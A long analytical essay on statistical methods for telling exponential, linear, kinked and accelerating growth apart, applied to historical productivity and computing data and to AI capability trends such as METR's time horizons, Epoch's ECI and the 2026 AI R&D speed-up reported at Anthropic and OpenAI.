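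Exponential and linear growth are hard to tell apart over short periods. Starting from 1, an exponential reaches e^(bt) after t years and a straight line reaches 1 + bt, so the gap is about (bt)²/2. With b at 2 percent and measurement noise of 1 percent, the gap takes ten years to reach twice the noise, even if the analyst already knows b. A break makes the two harder to separate. The economist Robert Solow's original US data, for 1909–1949, give little reason to prefer either model because the size of the increments changed around 1930.

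Additive growth needs breaks to fit the longer record too. The 2022 version puts them in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930. The next table uses the revision's figures, with productivity in 1930 set to 1.

| Period | Yearly increment | Growth rate at start | Growth rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
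| 1930–2019 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Productivity slightly more than tripled between 1650 and 1930, but the increment after 1930 was 40 times as large as the one after 1650. So even if growth is additive within each period, it is faster than exponential across periods.

The evidence for the breaks is uneven. Before 1890, Philippon infers productivity from British output per person and ignores changes in working hours, which probably rose. The series also switches from Britain to the United States in 1930, the year of the largest break. A formal test on US data alone still finds a break in 1933, so the switch alone doesn't explain it. Philippon gives no such test for the two earlier breaks.

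### What counts as no change

Three made-up series show how much depends on the baseline. Each starts at 100 and is measured once a decade for six decades. The first rises by 20 every decade, the second grows by 20 percent every decade, and the third grows by 10 percent a decade for the first three decades and 20 percent a decade after that.

| Series | Average increment, first and second half | Average growth, first and second half | If constant amounts are normal | If constant percentages are normal |
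|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 120, 140, 160, 180, 200, 220 | 20, then 20 | 17%, then 11% | No change | Slowdown |
| 100, 120, 144, 173, 207, 249, 299 | 24, then 42 | 20%, then 20% | Speed-up | No change |
| 100, 110, 121, 133, 160, 192, 230 | 11, then 32 | 10%, then 20% | Speed-up | Speed-up |

A test that allows only straight segments can show a sudden break in either of the first two series if it uses the wrong scale, even though neither changed suddenly. Even constant percentage growth, such as that of world output since 1970, counts as a slowdown if the baseline is a hyperbola.

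A change is more convincing if it shows up under several baselines. In Philippon's figures, the US productivity increment was slightly larger after 1990 than before, so the American slowdown appears only in percentage growth. In the euro area and Japan, the increments fell by more than half, so productivity slowed on either baseline.

### Computing power since 1900

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to modern computers, by how many standard calculations they perform per second. One unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War. In an earlier version, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that performance rose perhaps tenfold over the century before the war, or 2.3 percent a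 year. From 1940 to 2001, it grew by an average of 55 percent a year, doubling every 19 months. Nordhaus (2002), under the same title, reports an average of 30 to 35 percent a year for the whole century, which is well above the pre-war rate and well below the rate after 1940.

The measure of performance also changed during the war. Until about 1944, Nordhaus mostly used the time a machine took to add, and after that he used broader measures that include memory and other features. A mismatch between them could create a false jump, but not six decades of faster growth. At 55 percent a year, computing power rose about 400-billion-fold between 1940 and 2001, so even a tenfold error where the measures meet would hardly matter.

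It is harder to say whether the change was a kink. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) reports that Nordhaus estimated growth with straight segments that meet on the logarithmic scale. This method measures the average rate in each period but doesn't by itself compare a kink with a smooth curve. The answer also depends heavily on the sparse early data. If Kurzweil's early doubling time of three years held from 1900 to 1940, computing power grew about ten-thousandfold, far more than Nordhaus's tenfold in a century. Some of the difference may come from how each measured computing power.

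Nagy and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Nordhaus. They could reject a single exponential for all six of their measures of information technology, but not superexponential growth with shrinking doubling times. Rejecting a single exponential doesn't rule out a kinked line, though, because its doubling time also shrinks, if only once. Their kinked and smooth curves were close together over the years with data, and their objection to the kink concerned forecasting, so the evidence for smooth acceleration over a kink is weak.

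Later data count against continued acceleration, at least for general-purpose processors. Coyle and Hampton found that processor performance improved about 100-fold between 2000 and the early 2020s, a doubling time of a little over three years. Smooth acceleration would have shortened the doubling time below the one year that Kurzweil gave for 2005.

When the slowdown began depends on the measure. Processors' speed on a single task grew more slowly after about 2005, while the number of tasks they complete in a given time kept growing as fast as before until about 2015. Coyle and Hampton chose both dates in advance, 2005 because shrinking transistors had recently stopped bringing proportional savings in power, and 2015 mainly to space the dates evenly. The fit therefore shows that growth was slower after 2015 than before, but not that it changed in that year. Coyle and Hampton also find that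 the cost of computing kept falling rapidly once they include graphics chips and cloud services, so the choice of machines also matters.

The kinked line did not predict the slowdown either. At 55 percent a year, computing power would have grown about 15,000-fold between 2000 and 2022, compared with an actual increase of roughly 100-fold for processors. Nordhaus measured whole computers rather than processors, but that is unlikely to explain a 150-fold gap. An accelerating curve that matched Nordhaus's growth rate in 2000 would have overestimated growth by even more.

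## AI capability trends and the speed-up of 2024

Records of AI capability each cover only a few years and one or two dozen leading models. They show fairly clearly that progress sped up around 2024, but much less clearly whether the trend steepened suddenly at a kink, steepened gradually, or made one large jump. The case for a kink depends heavily on three old models.

### METR's seven-month doubling

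Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They measured 12 frontier models, the most capable of their day, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to its o3 in April 2025. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons over time gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days.

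They also tried a straight line on the ordinary scale and a hyperbola, and both fitted poorly. None of the curves they compared had a break. They left out the double exponential because, with only 12 points, they expected the extra parameters to fit noise. They also left out the logistic, because its early part looks like an exponential and nothing suggested that growth was levelling off.

The exponential accounted for at least 96 percent of the variation in the logarithms. This is weak evidence for a constant rate, because a high percentage is easy to reach when a series rises several thousandfold. Suppose horizons had doubled every seven months until March 2024 and every four months after that, without any noise. A single straight line, fitted at the release dates of 18 frontier models up to February 2026, would still account for 98 percent of the variation.

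Kwa and colleagues noticed signs of a faster pace. o3 lay further above the trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and the doubling time appeared shorter among models from 2024 and 2025. With only seven such models, they had little confidence in the faster trend and called for a formal test for a change of slope. Their central forecast for an AI with a one-month horizon (167 working hours) was mid-2029, or roughly 2027 if the recent pace continued.

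In January 2026 METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The table gives the doubling times before and after the change, with 95 percent intervals where METR reports them. METR did not retest the three models from before 2023, so the new doubling time for the whole record uses the old values for those models.

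| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure did not change, but the gap between the earlier and later rates widened. The new horizon estimates are 35 and 57 percent lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55 percent higher for GPT-5. Between GPT-2 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the horizon doubled about every 216 days on the old values and every 256 days on the new ones. The rate since 2024 is nearly three times the earlier rate on the new values, compared with about twice on the old ones, mainly because METR changed the tasks. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

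### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI had already looked for a break in two measures before its April 2026 study. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a kink in the ECI in April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration of METR's time horizons in October 2024. The April 2026 study tested eight curves on four measures, using the expanding-window method described in the fifth section.

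The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability built from several benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves were:

- one straight line
- two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with a kink, if BIC favoured one
- five smooth curves that accelerate at different speeds: a line plus a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola

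The time horizons were already in logarithms, so applying this list's exponential to them gives the double exponential described in the second section. For the same reason, the hyperbola in this list is steeper than the one described there.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways. One used only models that set a record on release, and another used the main numbered releases of three companies. The other two gave a value for every day, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing a line between successive records. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

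The two separate lines gave the best forecasts up to six months ahead across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. They show the jump described in the first section, followed by a trend two to three times faster. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives similar figures for the ECI, with 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest. But several accelerating curves also performed well on each measure. When Epoch AI left out single observations, or a tenth of the record at a time for the daily series, the ranking of the leading curves was too unstable to settle on one growth rate.

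The two lines benefited from hindsight, which their forecasting scores do not account for. Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models in 2026, when their importance was already clear. A forecaster in the autumn of 2024 would have had to guess that the first few reasoning models belonged to a new trend and that the next record-setters would follow it too. The smallest training sets end in January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for the ECI, before any reasoning model existed, so the second line could help only at later cutoffs. The result is good evidence that the two groups progressed differently, but weaker evidence that anyone could have used the split to forecast.

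The three measures also overlap in what they test, as all of them lean towards programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply in these fields because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because developers have not trained models for the benchmark's setting, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The WeirdML series also contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and the sixth section showed that such a short baseline makes a break much harder to detect.

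The exact ECI figures may still change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch in November 2026, seven months after the study, to a Bayesian method for calculating the index.

### How well the data date the kink

Two forum analyses of the record-setting models in METR's data also favoured a kink. One used BIC and compared the kink only with a straight line. The other used AIC and also tested a quadratic. The kink still ranked first, with a break in March 2024 for 50 percent horizons and April 2024 for 80 percent horizons.

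The first analyst then removed a random fifth of the points, refitted the kink, and repeated this many times. The median break date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May. The latest dates were only about three weeks after the median, but in one run in twenty the break fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

This spread understates the uncertainty, because any two of the reduced samples share most of their points. When a fifth of the data is left out, the usual correction is to double the spread, although this is only approximate for a break date. Even the doubled range ends before October 2024, Epoch AI's date for the same measure. The break date evidently depends more on the choice of models and method than the resampling suggests. That choice also affects the explanation, because the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024,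 after the earlier break date but before Epoch AI's.

The next table applies the earlier sections' arithmetic to the actual release dates of 18 frontier models to show where the evidence for a kink comes from. It assumes a true kink in March 2024 and noise of half a doubling. In each range, the lower figure assumes that the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, and the higher figure assumes that it falls to 3.5. Leads are in AIC points, before any penalty for extra parameters.

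| Models included | Expected lead of kink over straight line | Expected lead of kink over quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| All 18, from GPT-2 in 2019 | 23 to 40 | 3 to 6 |
| The 15 since GPT-4 in March 2023 | 3 to 6 | Less than 1 |

With the full record, an analyst can be confident that growth sped up and should find moderate evidence for a kink over a quadratic. Without GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the data no longer favor a kink, and the evidence for a speed-up is only modest. These three models are spread over 2019 to 2022 and determine the slope of the early line. They also failed nearly every task that takes people more than a minute, so their horizons come almost entirely from a separate set of very short tasks.

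Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) found the same pattern. Moss estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, and modelled ability over time as a line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve with a ceiling. On the revised data, which begin in 2023, all four fitted about equally well. When Moss added the older models, a visible kink appeared that none of the smooth curves followed easily, but Moss did not fit a kinked line.

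The forecasts from the recent data differ greatly. The brackets show 95 percent intervals, which Moss considers too narrow because they treat the human times as exact.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
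| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly differed from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about when that would happen.

The speed-up may also be temporary. The post *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. Two years of 3.5-month doublings, followed by a return to seven months, would leave horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend but growing no faster. In a long enough record, this would appear as a jump spread over two years. One commenter saw signs of a temporary speed-up in the 80 percent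 horizons, which seemed to return to the earlier slope after o3.

The 80 percent time horizon, the length of task a model is estimated to complete 80 percent of the time, is too sensitive to the method to settle whether the 2024 speed-up was a sudden break or smooth acceleration. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable changes in the curve relating success to task length alter the 80 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by about a factor of two.

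### The logistic that peaked in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in February 2026 that a slowdown was as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues compared this logistic with METR's exponential and with three curves that combine a model's basic ability with a separate contribution from reasoning. The typical miss in the table is the square root of their mean squared error.

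| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) | What the fit tried to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 | Horizons in minutes |
| Two logistics | 204 | 14 | Successes on individual tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 | Logarithms of horizons |
| Two splines (flexible curves) | 512 | 23 | Successes on individual tasks |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 | Successes on individual tasks |

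The errors are all measured in minutes, but only the single logistic was fitted to minimize error in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

Fitting in minutes also gives the older models almost no influence on the curve. An error of 5 minutes is 3 percent of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon but about 150 times GPT-2's. A logistic with the published midpoint, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an early doubling time of 12 weeks nearly reproduces the reported error. It fits the two most recent years of the data well but the earlier years very badly. Extended backwards, it gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 15 seconds, while METR's estimate was 5.4 minutes. It gives GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second instead of 2 seconds.

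The logistic curve's ceiling is easy to test because it is twice the curve's value at the midpoint. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The midpoint value was therefore about 105 minutes, so the ceiling is about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

METR had already measured a higher value. In December 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes on the old tasks, though the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Globaia reports that the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours by April, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

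Part of the gap could come from the change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to 5.4 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is still more than twice that, and it is 7.2 hours on only the tasks that METR has never published. The single logistic's estimate of where growth would level off proved wrong within months.

The two-logistic curve is a more serious proposal. It gives the horizon as

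horizon = constant × base × (1 + c × reasoning),

where base and reasoning are both logistic functions of the release date, c is a constant, and reasoning counts as zero for models that do not use it. The last factor has the same form as the staggered gains in the second section. It climbs from 1 to 1 + c and then stops, so it can speed growth up for a while. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, ordinary improvements were running out just as reasoning took over, and growth will stop unless a further breakthrough arrives.

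Ge and colleagues also prove a result about products of logistic curves, but it uses a simplified version in which every factor grows from the start, so the product's growth rate can only fall. The result shows that overlapping technologies can sustain growth for a long time before it levels off, but it can't explain why growth sped up in 2024. The fitted curve can explain the speed-up because its reasoning factor starts at 1 and applies only to some models.

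The fitted version has not forecast well either. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, that exponential reaches about six hours by then, but Opus 4.6 had reached twice that five months earlier. If base ability had nearly levelled off by June 2026, the final ceiling would be about twice the value at that date, or around 12 hours. These results don't rule out the general idea, since a third logistic could always follow. As Ge and colleagues say, whether to expect one is a question about AI research that we cannot answer from the curve.

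### Whether the bend is in the ruler

The speed-up could also come from how capability is measured. The longest tasks are an obvious possible source, because recent models are close to the limit of what METR's task set can measure. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction and warns that it is larger for recent models. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. METR later corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours.

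The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest. It finds that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The highest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30 percent, but METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

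An error of this kind has little effect on the speed-up of 2024. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. Cutting the last horizon by 30 percent removes half a doubling, and cutting it by 60 percent removes 1.3. Even the larger cut raises the average doubling time over the two years only to about 106 days, far below the earlier 216 to 256. The same error matters a great deal over a few months. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are only 1.2 doublings apart on the new tasks, so a 60 percent cut to the later value would erase the difference.

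Another possible explanation is that task length hardly affects difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, as Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen found. Frontier models passed through this range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so steady progress could have looked like a speed-up.

Nguyen and Fithian recalculated the horizons with a curve that allows for the flat range. This curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than the standard method, and it substantially changed the horizons of several GPT-4-era models. They also scored each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

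The match makes the flat range an unlikely cause of the bend in METR's graph. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so it does not account for the flat range and in effect plots ability. The bend is therefore in the ability scores too. Fast growth also continued after models left the flat range in late 2024, which does not fit this explanation.

The essay from the first section, which argues that no measure of AI capability has a dependable unit, suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may have shown a speed-up at the same time because they share a flaw. Both join easier, older tests to harder, newer ones. If the newer tests separate strong models from slightly weaker ones more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up once models reach them.

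METR's data join tasks that take people less than a minute to tasks that take longer. A long task requires many steps in a row, so a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. With 20 independent steps, for example, raising the success rate per step from 95 to 98 percent raises the chance of finishing from 36 to 67 percent. For the ECI, the essay cites the many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning that appeared from 2024 onwards. On average, they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. The ECI's formula allows for differences in sharpness, but only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as ability rises.

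The argument also explains why WeirdML V2, the exception, shows no speed-up: it is a single benchmark with no join. Two measures that share a flaw would count as little more than one piece of evidence, even if their dates agree closely.

The join between the very short tasks and the longer ones comes too early to explain a kink in time horizons in 2024. Kwa and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 succeeded on 95 percent of the very short tasks and 1 percent of their main set of longer ones, while GPT-4 succeeded on 98 and 23 percent. Models had therefore crossed the join by March 2023, a year before the usual estimate of the break. The join does weaken the comparison between a kink and a smooth curve, because that comparison relies on the three models before the join.

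The longer tasks alone also show a speed-up. On the revised set, METR gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-4o about 5 minutes in May 2024, half a doubling in 14 months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, another 3.6 doublings in nine months. All three figures come from the same tasks, so a change of test cannot explain the faster growth, though greater sharpness among the longest tasks might explain some of it.

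That defence does not apply to the ECI, because its mix of benchmarks changed during 2024. Testing the objection for the ECI would require a fixed set of questions hard enough to challenge the models of 2026 but easy enough to separate those of 2023. WeirdML V2 comes closest among Epoch AI's measures, but it has too little early data to show whether its straight-line trend is typical.

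## The 2026 speed-up and the search for its cause

In 2026 two more records appeared to steepen, AECI (Anthropic's own version of the ECI) and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Both have too few points after the supposed break to show the shape of the change, and the surest remedy is to wait for more. In the meantime, people have looked for evidence elsewhere, including what went into the research, when each developer sped up, and whether other measures steepened too.

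### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study whether Anthropic's research was accelerating. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

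*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3. The estimate depends almost as much on the analyst's choices as on noise in the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, so Anthropic probably did speed up, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

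By Lorica's account, METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the 80 percent refers to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour.

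Both the slope and its cause matter under Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the threshold applies only if AI is plausibly the reason for the speed-up. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### A jump with one model family

The simplest alternative is that Anthropic made one unusually good model. Claude Mythos came out in April 2026. Todd estimated soon afterwards, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it represented six months of progress on AECI in two months. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. A one-off increase in size brings future gains forward without changing the later rate of progress.

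After a pure jump, later models should rise in parallel with the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test this. A jump alone does not fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, the ratio is 1.69. So allowing for a jump removes roughly a quarter to a third of the speed-up that METR's single ratio implies. The lines have no confidence intervals, so they show that a jump followed by a steeper slope is possible, but not that it is the most likely explanation.

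The evidence that the speed-up was more than a one-time jump comes mainly from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models only, one could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models lie too high to fit that pattern.

The slope also depends on which models an analyst includes. dprkay's line for Anthropic's models other than Mythos rises by 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos line rises by 27 to 29. At these rates the lower line, for the other models, would soon cross the Mythos line, so at least one of the slopes must change. dprkay suggests that the smaller models are catching up because Anthropic can train them on Mythos's output. If so, part of their fast recent progress would be temporary.

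### From a faster pace to a compounding one

If the slope did change, it may stay at its new value or keep rising. Cotra argues that it could rise very quickly, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra starts from the doubled pace and works out how much faster researchers must be working:

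1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which multiply the effect of that compute. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed twice as much as compute, the answer would be 2.5 times. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
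2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to the square root of labour. Labour must then have risen by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers therefore need ever more help just to hold the new pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

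Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. The agreement is weak support for the calculation, because a different weight for labour in the second step would change the result considerably. Todd also points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Even if AI assistance did double the pace, the pace may not keep doubling. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The third link counts against compounding, because the same exhaustion of easy ideas slows the loop.

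Davidson considers the first link much stronger than before METR's assessment, because a moderate gain in capability seems to have added a lot of labour. The second is somewhat stronger, because progress accelerated even though growth in compute had not. This contradicts the view that a shortage of compute for experiments cancels any gain in labour, though such a shortage could still develop later. The third link is only a little stronger. Davidson concludes that the loop could still turn out either way, which seems a fair reading of one change in slope.

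dprkay's guess lies between a single kink and runaway growth. On this account, the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, is already a form of superexponential growth.

### One break per developer

Anthropic could also have sped up without any feedback loop. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separated the ECI by developer. The 2024 speed-up appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose trend steepened only in late 2025. Each company's trend is close to straight except for one point where its slope roughly doubled, although the data are sparse. The later break could therefore have the same cause as the earlier one, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would have reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

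nostalgebraist adds that the frontier, meaning the best score from any developer, did not double its speed twice. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the leading developer should now be progressing about four times as fast as before 2024.

The frontier's growth rate can nevertheless change more often than any single developer's. For example, on an index like the ECI, a hypothetical Developer A gains 6 points a year until year 2 and 12 a year after that, while a hypothetical Developer B gains 8 points a year until year 4 and 16 a year after that.

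| Year | Developer A | Developer B | Best score | Gain in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 106 | 102 | 106 | 6 |
| 2 | 112 | 110 | 112 | 6 |
| 3 | 124 | 118 | 124 | 12 |
| 4 | 136 | 126 | 136 | 12 |
| 5 | 148 | 142 | 148 | 12 |
| 6 | 160 | 158 | 160 | 12 |
| 7 | 172 | 174 | 174 | 14 |
| 8 | 184 | 190 | 190 | 16 |

The best score bends at year 2 and again at year 6.5, and its pace rises from 6 points a year to 16, although neither developer more than doubled its own pace. The second bend appears because B overtook A, two and a half years after B's actual break. Nothing changed for either developer at year 6.5, so searching that year's news would not reveal the cause.

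If each developer's scores rise in a straight line, the frontier can steepen but never flatten, because a developer can overtake the leader only by improving faster. An analyst who follows only record scores will therefore sometimes find acceleration even if no developer changed pace.

This effect cannot produce METR's figure of 1.9, because AECI covers Anthropic alone, but it helps explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. In the invented example, B's pace doubles at year 4. Because A had already sped up, the best score rises only about 1.1 times as fast over the next four years as over the previous two.

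Totals across developers can also mislead. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, overall growth moved towards Anthropic's rate, as in the plain sum of exponentials from the third section. But the changing mix does not explain all of the speed-up, because Anthropic's own revenue grew at an annualised 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026.

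METR judges that non-AI factors mattered more in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's account of how the break began. The two disagree about what sustains the faster pace now, and most of METR's evidence on this is redacted.

### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's losses began to fall faster at a different date. Pachocki published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their two-line fit, described in the first section. In that fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. At these rates, loss fell by about 0.07 in the roughly three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

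Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish AI news site, reports that METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio is so sensitive to the fit partly because the early slope is close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

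That flat stretch suggests another explanation, which gw (2026) proposes in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then several delayed improvements arrived together. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to apply its accumulated research and train a larger model. gw is not certain of this explanation but calls it the hypothesis to beat. Brockman made his remark months before OpenAI published its loss figures, so the explanation was not invented to fit the curve.

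With a backlog, the slope before the break would understate the underlying pace and the slope after it would overstate it. Over the four years, loss fell by about 0.19, or 0.047 a year, which is twice the slope before the break but less than a third of the slope after it. If gw is right, the decline should slow towards roughly that rate once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into longer pieces, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, later models would look worse than they are, and the early line would be too flat. This could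 exaggerate the ratio but could not create the steep fall in 2026, long after the change.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The companies measure loss on different text, so their levels aren't directly comparable. Still, Anthropic had no long flat stretch and has the weaker break, which favours gw's explanation for the size of OpenAI's break. But both companies may have sped up in the same year, which a backlog at OpenAI alone would not explain.

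### Measures that did not bend together

If progress as a whole had accelerated in early 2026, other measures should have shown a break too. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggest in a note of 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. The note has had less review than METR's research reports.

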